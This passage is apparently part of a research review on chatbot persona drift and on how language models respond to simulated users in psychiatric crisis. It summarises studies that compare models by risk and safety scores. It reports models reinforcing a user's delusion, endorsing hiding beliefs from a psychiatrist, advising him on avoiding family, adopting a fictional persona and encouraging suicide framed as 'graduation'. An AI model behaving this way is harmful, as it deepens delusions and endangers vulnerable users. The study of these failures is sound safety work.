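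At least with fixed scripts, default replies did not become steadily warmer in the tests by Reani and colleagues, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that long conversations make every chatbot warmer. In DeepSeek-V3, the distance between cold and default replies shrank by 1.15 points over 100 turns, but the cold replies became only 0.82 points warmer, so the default replies must have cooled by about 0.33 points. The other two models show the same pattern.

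*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an accident with "Paul", an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Paul answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Automated checks had been running in the same conversation, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that their repetition had worn away the persona.

The actual cause was a software fault that supplied Paul's description at the start of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history remained. When the program included the description on every turn, 46 attempts failed to reproduce the problem. Without it, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, and one automated check did as much damage as fifteen. But the persona held in all 20 sessions where a conversation that strongly showed Paul's character came just before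 the description disappeared.

Some of the affected agents later seemed to return to normal. Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest generally identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. These are small samples from one model, but they show that a chatbot can keep chatting in a familiar way after losing its assigned identity, with no obvious sign of the change to the user.

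### An underspecified role or an imperfect disposition

When a model reverts to "Claude", it is unclear how much of a character the default assistant is. In the influential essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers never properly defined this character. When they first asked a model to predict what a helpful AI assistant would write, no such assistant existed for the model to have read about. *Jan's shortform* summarises the argument as saying that instructions and training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness constrain the role only lightly. The assistant's other traits emerge as people write about chatbots and later models train on that writing.

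On this view, we should expect drift. If nobody has decided how the assistant feels about being confided in, the model has to infer it from the conversation, which might be an evening of intimate messages. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist recommends describing a full character that people would want to have around and making that the main part of training. Helpfulness and refusals should then follow from the character, so that people could predict both.

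The rival view is that post-training gives the model a real disposition, which some contexts can overcome. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Anthropic already trains Claude to match a rich description, using a consistent evaluator. Another, evhub, agreed with most of the essay but argued that post-training influences the model far more than any text about AI it was trained on beforehand. The two sides disagree about how completely training has defined the assistant's character, but they share a good deal, and Anthropic lists nostalgebraist among the people who had already discussed the ideas behind its persona selection model.

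Existing tests give some evidence that a model's manner comes from the model itself and some that it depends on the conversation. Different models reached different, repeatable end points from the same opening, and an agent that lost its assigned name called itself Claude. Both results suggest a disposition that belongs to the model. In *ContextEcho*, however, real work of almost any kind changed the preferences that models expressed, though they mostly still gave assistant-like answers to questions about identity, such as whether they were AIs. Training may have fixed the model's identity as an assistant but left many of its preferences, and perhaps how close it gets to a user, to vary with the conversation.

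A better test would begin with three versions of the long conversation about Dana, one intimate, one curt and one neutral. Each would end with the same request for a spreadsheet formula, followed by twenty ordinary questions. If each model returned to the same manner after all three versions, and that manner differed between models, this would suggest that the manner is a disposition of the model. If a model's manner still differed between the three versions, its role would seem to depend on the preceding text. The questions should include some on which the user is wrong, because answers with the same tone could still differ in judgement.

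Researchers could also train the same base model twice, once on a short list of traits and once on a full character, and give both versions the same conversations, including kinds absent from their training. If the version with the full character kept its manner much better, nostalgebraist's diagnosis would look right. If both drifted equally, more description would not be enough, and developers would have to strengthen the model's tendency to stay in character.

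## Controlled comparisons of models in long delusional conversations

Shifts in a chatbot's persona matter more when the user is losing touch with reality and the chatbot has to notice. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation with a user who was developing a delusion, a false belief held firmly against the evidence. As the models received more of the conversation, some reinforced the delusion more and others intervened more strongly.

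### The same conversation at three depths

In September 2025, a researcher used the ChatGPT app to talk to GPT-5 Instant as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who often feels detached from his surroundings. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, Lee went from wondering whether reality is a computer simulation to being convinced of it. The researchers based the story on published cases and on talks with psychiatrists who had treated similar patients, and they left the transcript unedited.

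After 50 turns, Lee and the chatbot share a theory of the simulation, and the chatbot has treated some of his odd perceptions as signs of the simulation. By the end, the chatbot calls itself Anima and says it is becoming conscious, and it and Lee keep a log of evidence together. Lee depends on it heavily and believes he has an administrator's power to edit reality.

In December 2025, the team sent new messages from Lee to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. They included either none of the conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116 turns before each message. They used the API, which lets programmers send text to a model without the chat app. The API presents the earlier replies as the model's own, so each model had to continue a conversation it seemed to have helped create.

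There were sixteen test messages. In some, Lee plans to stop his psychiatric medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cut off his family. In others, he asks whether the chatbot loves him, or describes suicide as a kind of graduation. The models received twelve of the messages at every depth and the other four only after the full conversation, because those four made no sense without it. One reply for each combination of model, message and depth gave 200 replies in total.

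Raters scored 195 of the replies from 0 to 3 on ten qualities. The risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion as true, adding new delusional material, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the chatbot's own nature. The safety score averages the ratings for testing the belief against reality, showing concern, directing Lee to outside help, and calming the situation. Warmth and flattery had separate scores. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much conversation came before it. Their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect) of .86 on 40 replies scored by three people and .89 on 20 scored by two. One person scored each of the other 135.

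### Where the models diverged

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Risk as context grew | Safety as context grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change (p = .052) | No clear change (p = .141) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Rose (p = .013) | No clear change (p = .121) |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Rose (p < .001) | Fell (p = .005) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | No clear change (p = .497) | Rose (p = .007) |
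| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Fell (p = .010) | Rose (p < .001) |

The models fell into two groups, and every model in one group differed from every model in the other by a statistically significant amount. The ranking of the models was also much the same from one test message to the next. Kendall's W, which measures this consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.84 for the risk scores.

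GPT-4o changed the most. Its risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's risk score also tended to rise, but the increase was not quite statistically significant, and the score was already 1.65 on Lee's first message.

In the safer group, most of the improvement came in the first 50 turns. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79, though Claude's slipped to 2.47 after the full conversation. The full-depth averages include three messages that the models received only at that depth, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The significance tests use only the twelve shared messages, so they avoid this problem.

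The replies suggest that more context helped because it made a charitable reading of Lee's messages implausible. When Lee opened a conversation by asking for help recruiting followers to repair the simulation, GPT-5.2 took his language as a metaphor and offered to help with a creative manifesto. After 50 turns, it refused to design experiments on reality and told Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed and self-reinforcing. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats the earlier conversation as a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate.

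Lee's history is evidence about Lee, as the sister's calls were in the Dana example, but not evidence that the world is a simulation. GPT-4o had the same history as GPT-5.2 but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

One of Claude's improvements is harder to defend on these grounds. When Lee first asked whether it loved him, Claude said it could not give a confident yes or no. After 50 turns, it firmly described itself as a language model that reflected Lee's ideas back to him. The firmer answer was probably better for Lee, and it scored better under the raters' scheme, but Claude's nature had not changed between the two answers.

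### How the riskier models failed

GPT-4o was sycophantic and mostly accepted what Lee told it. When he wanted to stop his mood stabilisers, it advised him to consult the prescriber but agreed that they dulled his view of the simulation. It also endorsed keeping his beliefs from his psychiatrist. However, it added less delusional material than Grok or Gemini and was the least warm of the five models. Raters found little outright flattery in any of the five.

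Grok seemed to treat Lee's messages as the opening of a story. When Lee wrote, with no earlier conversation, that a reflection had moved by itself, Grok confirmed a haunting and prescribed a ritual with an iron nail and a psalm recited backwards. In its written reasoning, Grok sometimes noted that the user appeared to be role-playing, but it never asked whether he was. It also gave the most practical advice, including steps for avoiding Lee's family. When Lee described suicide as graduation, Grok encouraged him, and it affirmed the idea again in four of five reruns.

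Gemini failed more subtly, often trying to prevent harm without questioning the delusion, which Nicholls and colleagues call harm reduction within the frame. After 50 turns, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication, arguing that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches. It also opposed suicide, but only by appealing to the rules of the simulation. If Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood those rules, he would have no reason to accept its argument for staying alive.

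The same approach led Gemini to cut Lee off from people who might have helped. It refused to write to his family about the simulation because they might see a mental breakdown and intervene, which it presented as a threat to Lee and itself. When the researchers later revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini accurately described how it had reinforced a crisis. GPT-4o defended its performance when given the same message. So Gemini could recognise the problem once it was told about the test, but it didn't act on that knowledge while the story continued.

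### Using the relationship to change course

If a chatbot starts disagreeing with someone after weeks of agreement, the user may feel betrayed and leave with the delusion intact. To address this, Claude usually began with some version of "Lee, I need to pause here." It then said that it was not Anima, took responsibility for having encouraged the belief, and asked him to contact a friend, a crisis line or an emergency room. It told him that it was not abandoning him and was changing course because it cared what happened to him.

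GPT-5.2 also apologised for earlier replies and quoted Lee's words back to him as a reason for concern. He had called the chatbot the only part of reality he was certain of, and GPT-5.2 identified this as a warning sign of over-reliance. When Lee asked for the letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused and drafted a different one, in which he said that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed support.

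Neither model had written the replies it apologised for, but this can also happen in real use, because a company can replace a model in the middle of a user's long conversation. The new model then has to continue from the old one's replies. The transcript came from GPT-5, so GPT-5.2 was correcting mistakes made by an earlier version of the same product.

Claude was less reliable after the full conversation. When Lee shared his plan to recruit followers, it replied, "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real," and objected only that the plan could hurt people. In another reply, it called itself Anima again while encouraging him to seek outside help. These replies resembled Gemini's but were rare.

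### The cost of a warm intervention

Claude's warmth score rose from 2.17 after 50 turns to 2.80 after 116, the highest in the study. Claude used much of that warmth to persuade Lee to turn to other people. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that warmth makes users trust a chatbot more, whether its advice is good or bad. But a user who feels understood may also grow more attached to the chatbot and come back to it instead of calling a friend as it advised.

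In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls adds that features designed to increase intimacy could plausibly increase the risk of delusions for the same reason.

GPT-5.2 kept more distance. It told Lee, "I should never be the only thing holding you steady," and relied on lists and long, formal explanations. This distance might limit dependence, but someone who has just lost the one companion that seemed to believe him might find it cold, and could easily switch to a more agreeable chatbot. The study can't show which approach works better because Lee was fictional, so there was no real decision about whether to make the call.

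### What happens with other scripts and newer models

All of these results concern one man with one delusion. The conversation became stranger as it became longer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and content. Running the same test messages after an equally long conversation about gardening would have helped separate them. With one reply per combination and twelve shared messages, the study could also miss moderate changes, perhaps including Grok's. The GPT-4o version dated from May 2024, before the updates that made it more flattering, and OpenAI has since retired the model. The other companies have also released newer models.

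The most important limit is that the tested models did not write their side of the conversation history. A model like Claude Opus 4.5 might never have let the conversation get that far. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, addressed this by sending fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, and having each model write its own side of the conversation. The user starts with stress and questions about online privacy and gradually becomes psychotic. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

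The three Claude 4.5 models did so between days 3 and 6, the two versions of GPT-5.1 on days 7 and 14, and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are successive versions from the same company, so we can't reliably predict how a model will behave from which company made it.

Recognising the problem early did not always lead to good advice. GPT-5.1 never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, even though the chatbot had become part of the delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, when the user had reported little more than a bad night and worries about being watched, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. Claude Opus 4.5 combined strong emotional support with advice to step away on 23 of the 30 days, which suggests a model can do both. However, the raters agreed poorly about emotional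 support, and because the script was fixed, the user never reacted to any of this advice.

Results from a newer model give reason to doubt that more context reliably helps even the safer systems. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and used an LLM judge to grade newer models' replies. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. The rate rose to 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages preceding each excerpt. Delusional replies also became more common with added context.

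These findings may be compatible with the improvement in GPT-5.2. Lee's messages contained few clear warnings on their own, so the first 50 turns supplied information that a careful model could use. The excerpts from real users were already up to 20 messages long and came from the middle of a crisis. Hundreds of further messages may have added little new evidence of danger while giving the model much more delusional text to continue. Claude's small decline between 50 and 116 turns fits this explanation, but neither study tested it.

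These newer versions still differed greatly between companies. In excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had endorsed a delusion, GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2% of replies, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. Larger studies with simulated users also found that concerning behaviour was widespread but less common in newer models. One of these, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used 810 conversations.

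### The same model in the app and through the API

All five models in the Lee experiment ran through the API with no system prompt, which is not how most people use a chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Princeton University, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the API and the ChatGPT app. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic experiences and similar subjects, and used each one to start a separate conversation with each model in each setting, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

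Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking. Kimi K2 was told not to start the delusional thinking itself. For the app, research assistants copied every message between it and Kimi K2 by hand. Two people then marked each instance of eight behaviours in the chatbot's replies and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per reply, and they can exceed 3 because a reply may contain several instances.

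| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Praise or flattery | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

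GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. GPT-5 showed fewer positive behaviours in the app than through the API, but this difference could be due to chance, since there were only 14 conversations in each setting. GPT-5 showed less than a sixth of GPT-4o's negative behaviour through the API and a little under a third in the app, so testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement.

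GPT-4o's replies in the app started with much less delusional and dramatic content than its replies through the API, but the two had converged after about 15 turns. Its referrals to outside help in the app peaked at turn 4 and then declined as the simulated user was getting worse. GPT-5 made about as many referrals in the app overall, but they increased as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after five turns would have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5 on this measure.

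The two human graders often disagreed. Their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and below 0.1 for harmful advice, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. The main pattern held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used, including an LLM judge.

The researchers could not determine why the settings differed. The app may add a system prompt, safety filters or tools, or run a differently trained version of the model. OpenAI had also announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. If this was happening during the tests, some app replies credited to GPT-4o came from a different model, which could explain some of the referrals to help.

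An outside tester can't easily correct for these differences. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the app and the API for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, one of which measured sycophancy. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts nor changing the API's settings reliably removed the gap. The researchers asked single questions in fresh chats with memory off. Differences could be larger in long conversations, where each reply affects the next.

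Results also depend on when a model is tested. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with those of an earlier benchmark that used the same 14 opening messages in August. GPT-5's negative behaviours outnumbered its positive ones by about ten to one in August, but the positive ones were well ahead by October. The model's API name had not changed, and OpenAI said it pointed to the version then used in ChatGPT.

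API tests are still the best way to give several models an identical history, which the app doesn't allow. They can show that one model resists a delusion where another adopts it, as the Lee experiment did, but not how often app users would get either response. To measure that, testers would have to repeat the long conversations in the app, with its memory and safety systems on.

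## Simulated users in distress, tested at scale

The Lee experiment followed a fixed script for one man with one delusion. To find out how chatbots treat many kinds of people, researchers have language models play the users. This lets them run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone in distress to a bad reply.

Each conversation involves three models. One plays the user from a written profile, which might describe a depressed person who wants the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve. Another is the chatbot under test, and the third is an LLM judge that scores the chatbot's replies, often turn by turn, for behaviours such as encouraging dependence or suggesting outside help. Each simulated user message responds to the chatbot's last reply, so a careless answer can change the rest of the conversation, as it could with a real person.

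*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that good scores on a fixed set of test messages also mean little once developers train models on that set. Simulated users, by contrast, write new messages every time.

### Which users get the worst replies

Weilnhammer and colleagues designed a systematic test called SIM-VAIL and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The test covered five psychological vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. They combined these with six things a user might want from a chatbot: confirmation of a belief, approval for a risky action, reassurance, a close bond with the chatbot, agreement that their symptoms were nothing serious, or admiration for an extreme state of mind.

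Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a user based on each of the 30 resulting profiles and talked to nine chatbots three times per profile, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. It also scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored whole conversations. The profiles did not allow the simulated users to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any chatbot failures were responses to milder messages.

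Simulated users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies and those with OCD the least concerning, with depression and insecure attachment in between. Replies were worst when users wanted a close bond, help with a risky action, or admiration for an extreme state, and best when they wanted reassurance. The user in the Dana example would probably fall in the middle both for condition and for what they wanted, because that user fears abandonment and wants a belief confirmed.

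How safely chatbots replied also depended on the combination of a user's condition and aim. They generally responded safely to users with OCD, but less so when those users wanted a close bond or help planning something risky. Mentally healthy control users with the same six aims received significantly less concerning replies.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary support can reinforce whatever keeps a particular person unwell, a pattern they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example for each vulnerability. Someone with mania describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep, the chatbot responds enthusiastically, and the user takes on more and sleeps less. Someone with OCD asks for reassurance about contamination, feels better for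 a while, and learns to ask again.

The low scores for OCD and for reassurance therefore need careful interpretation. Chatbots may handle these requests well, or a judge could overlook the harm that the theory predicts, because a reassuring answer to an anxious question looks kind and is often accurate.

SIM-VAIL's profiles differ from each other in many ways, so they can't show which feature of a user with psychosis makes the replies worse. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of delusions. They built 30 personas from 40 reports of real cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions, and ran 4,200 conversations with six models. Over 16 turns, each user moved from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to a risk of harming themselves or someone else. The conversations had two versions that began with the same casual turns. In one the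 user was only distressed, while in the other they also had a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission.

When users were deluded, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated the delusion to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. In the distress-only conversations, where users had no delusion to validate, the figure was below 6% for every model.

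A fairer comparison is how often the models directed users to professional or social support. They recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but the delusion made them intervene up to 4.5 times less often. A vulnerable model might urge a desperate user to get help, but treat the same despair as meaningful when it was part of a spiritual mission.

Aquilina and colleagues tried several remedies. Models handled ordinary distress more safely when they had to assess the user's distress before replying, but this didn't help with deluded users. Models did better with those users when they assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs and then wrote themselves a recommendation for how to respond. They were less likely to confirm the delusion, though they still referred deluded users to help less often than users who were only distressed. The models that most needed this remedy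 were also unreliable at spotting delusions. A company that relies on detecting sadness could therefore miss some of the people at greatest risk.

### Why replies get worse as a conversation goes on

In SIM-VAIL, the chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations progressed. The rise was steepest for mania and psychosis, and it came earlier when users wanted a close bond or admiration. A statistical analysis sorted the 810 conversations into four groups: those where the replies stayed safe, those where they worsened gradually, those where they became concerning soon after the first turn and remained so, and those where they worsened and then recovered.

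The design probably accounts for some of this rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played the user, had instructions to stay in character while planning messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. The score might therefore have risen because the simulated user pushed harder, even if the chatbot didn't drift.

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate these explanations. In each conversation that went badly wrong, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10. They then rewrote the user message just before it in a calmer form and had the chatbot reply afresh to both versions. The calmer version led to a much safer reply, which fits Lu and colleagues' evidence that models react mostly to the latest message.

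In the other experiment, they kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, then continued the conversation from both versions. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies in the corrected version scored about 0.4 points lower for concerning behaviour, and the gap did not shrink measurably. The effect was modest, but it came from changing a single reply, and it is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot's earlier answers influence its later ones. The safer reply may have given the chatbot a better example of its own behaviour to continue, and it may also have led the simulated user to write calmer messages.

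Aquilina and colleagues also found that the models were less likely to intervene the more they had already accepted the user's premises, whereas validating the user's emotions did not show the same link. This supports the distinction between tone and judgement, because it suggests that agreeing with someone about the cause of their fear makes a chatbot less able to help, while continuing to acknowledge the fear does not.

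Simulated users change too, which *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) measured using simulated users modelled on real people's Reddit posts. The researchers selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling detached from reality, and matched them with a comparison group who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano read five posts by each person and imitated that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models.

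The researchers used a classifier to give each message a DelusionScore, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the text is to contain delusion-related language. The score rose over the conversation for users modelled on people from the first group, and stayed level or fell for the comparison users. The researchers calculated that the first group's average increase was 233% relative to the comparison group. Language questioning reality and language showing compulsive reasoning increased most.

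When Shimgekar and colleagues made the chatbot's replies take account of the user's current score, the rise became much smaller. The replies must have contributed to the rise, because changing them would have made no difference if the simulator had been drifting by itself.

But the classifier learned from posts labelled according to the forum they came from, so it may partly detect talk about unreality rather than belief in it. Many people who feel detached from the world know that the feeling is a symptom. If such a person spends 34 turns describing it in growing detail to a chatbot that keeps asking about it, their score could rise even though they are no more convinced that the world is unreal.

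### When sympathy and responsibility conflict

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who were upset about something morally questionable and wanted to avoid responsibility for it. They drew the personas from 298 dialogues in a dataset of ethically sensitive conversations.

In pilot tests, some simulated users became hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat. The researchers therefore divided each conversation into five equal stages. Across these stages, the user hesitantly raises the problem, starts to judge others and distance themselves from it, grows angry, challenges the chatbot directly, and finally repeats their position with weary indifference. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but they failed more often as the user's emotion escalated.

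Deng and colleagues sorted these failures into three broad categories, with seven subtypes. In an invented example, a user has stopped visiting their father in a care home and insists that he wouldn't notice anyway. The chatbot might repeat the same stock sympathy every time, which would be an affective misalignment. It might fail at ethical guidance, either by lecturing the user or by not setting any limit. Or it could be so understanding about the user's exhaustion that it stops considering the father, which Deng and colleagues call a cross-dimensional trade-off because empathy has displaced responsibility.

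The trade-off is the hardest to detect, because a judge asked only about empathy would give the reply a high score, and combining everything into one score would hide it too. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that a single dimension, running from good therapeutic quality to generally harmful behaviour, accounted for 62% of the variation across their 13 scores. The second dimension, at about 9%, separated relational harms such as dependence from overt ones such as stigma or harm to others. The researchers warn that a company might reduce overt harm by making a chatbot more empathetic and so make its users more dependent on it.

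### What has improved in newer models

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, which published its results at the end of August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases.

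LLM judges graded the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut behaviours that Transluce noticed during the work.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never encouraged suicide and were more likely to help users find human support. That is a large improvement, but a user's risk still depends heavily on which chatbot they use. The wide range supports Luke Nicholls's view, quoted in Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, that this failure is preventable and not inherent to the technology. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that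 the Chinese models in Transluce's tests reinforced delusions more often than others and were less likely to direct users to other people.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a user presented a worrying situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own risk of suicide. According to Axios' *Study*, models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, so a model might urge the user to seek support and then complete the task anyway. Older models were more likely to complete the task without expressing concern.

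This is a failure of judgement that a test of tone would miss, and it need not involve persona drift. A chatbot may be in character while it calmly completes a writing task that it should have stopped to question.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce access that let it compare their apps with the API. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources. Transluce could no longer test GPT-4o in the app, where Kirgis and colleagues had found the model much safer than through the API.

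The four studies of users with psychiatric symptoms differ a good deal in design:

| Study | Simulated users | Length | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 combinations of vulnerability and aim | Up to 10 turns | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 |
| Transluce | 157 users, many of them edge cases | About 20 messages on average | Models released by July 2026 |
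| Aquilina and colleagues | 30 personas, with and without a delusion | 16 turns | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Imitations of Reddit users | 34 turns | GPT-5 |

Three of them compared models for safety and found very large differences. Newer versions also did better in SIM-VAIL, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score of the nine chatbots. Grok 4 was an exception, with the highest score. Only Transluce's results come close to describing the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. The companies have since replaced the models in SIM-VAIL, so its ranking is mainly of historical interest now. Its findings about which users are most at risk may stay relevant longer, although safer models could fail with different people.

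Models seem to differ more in how well they avoid harm than in how much they help. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models on a much wider range of subjects. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart in how often they showed desirable behaviour, but 38.6 points apart in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour. Emotional support was a common strength, so a user who judges a chatbot by how supportive it seems might notice little difference between a safe model and a risky one.

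### How far to trust the judges

All these results depend on LLM judges or classifiers, so it matters how well they agree with people. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians supplied 488 ratings of how concerning individual replies were. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the judge's, at 0.49, but two clinicians rating the same reply agreed even less, at 0.41, so by this standard the judge is about as good as another clinician.

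The two LLM judges agreed with each other at 0.91, far more closely than clinicians agreed with either the judge or each other. This consistency doesn't show that the judges were accurate, since they may apply similar standards for what counts as a bad reply. For whole conversations, agreement between the judge and a psychiatrist was higher, at 0.73, but the psychiatrist was the study's lead author.

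Agreement also depends on what people rate. Aquilina and colleagues had five trained annotators check a sample of 180 turns, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the annotators and the judge ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for the three safety measures, but only from 0.31 to 0.55 for the four empathy measures. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other about empathy, and least about whether a reply dismissed the user's emotions.

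People could not rate emotional validation consistently, though they could rate the confirmation of a delusion consistently. This weakens the study's evidence that validation does no damage. Noisy measurement tends to hide real relationships, so validation may have contributed to harm in a way that the study could not detect.

Results are similar for broader benchmarks. In ImpactBench, the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. This level of agreement is good enough to compare models over thousands of conversations, but experts would still dispute one verdict in six.

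A judge model may also favour models from its own family. In SIM-VAIL, Claude models played the users and scored the replies, and a Claude model did best, averaging 1.02 on a scale where 1 is the lowest and best possible score. When Weilnhammer and colleagues retested that model with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, its score rose to 1.9. This was still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the runner-up, had received in the original test, so they concluded that favouritism did not explain Claude's lead. The check is reassuring but incomplete, because GPT-5 was never scored under the new conditions, and its score might also have risen, or fallen.

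### How far to trust the simulated users

The clinicians rated 44% of the exchanges with SIM-VAIL's simulated users as reading like genuine ones and only 1% as clearly artificial. However, a single exchange can look genuine even when the whole conversation is unlikely, and few real people would steer a chatbot towards failure so steadily for ten turns. SIM-VAIL's scores can therefore be used to compare models and simulated users, but not to estimate how often real conversations go wrong.

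Simulated users may also fail to come across as intended. When two raters with training in clinical psychology checked messages written for *Lost in Delusion*, their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (0.81) but the intended presence or absence of a delusion only moderately (0.57). Some users meant to seem deluded may not have, and some meant not to may have. If so, the study may have underestimated how much a delusion affects the replies.

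Shimgekar and colleagues checked whether their simulated users wrote like the people they imitated. On a measure of psychological word use, similarity scores were 0.75–0.80 with the person they imitated and 0.61–0.70 with a random person from the same matched group, so the imitation captured something individual about each person's style. The real person might still have reacted differently to the chatbot, and the posts dated from 2019, before any of these chatbots existed.

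Transluce had better information about real use because OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and gave it anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. It used these patterns to make the simulated users more realistic. This made Transluce partly dependent on companies whose products it was grading. To let others judge its independence, it published a template of its legal agreements with them, along with the transcripts and the judges' results. It also published the user profiles, so developers could now train their models to handle those 157 simulated users specifically.

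Most of this work concerns emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says the same of the field in general, and presents the company's own benchmark as a way to cover more ordinary difficulties. Someone who has slept badly for weeks and thinks their friends dislike them may never show the warning signs that these judges look for. Even the longest of these conversations lasted 34 turns, while a real user may return every evening for months to a chatbot that keeps notes on what they said.

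## Memory and user profiles carried from one conversation to the next

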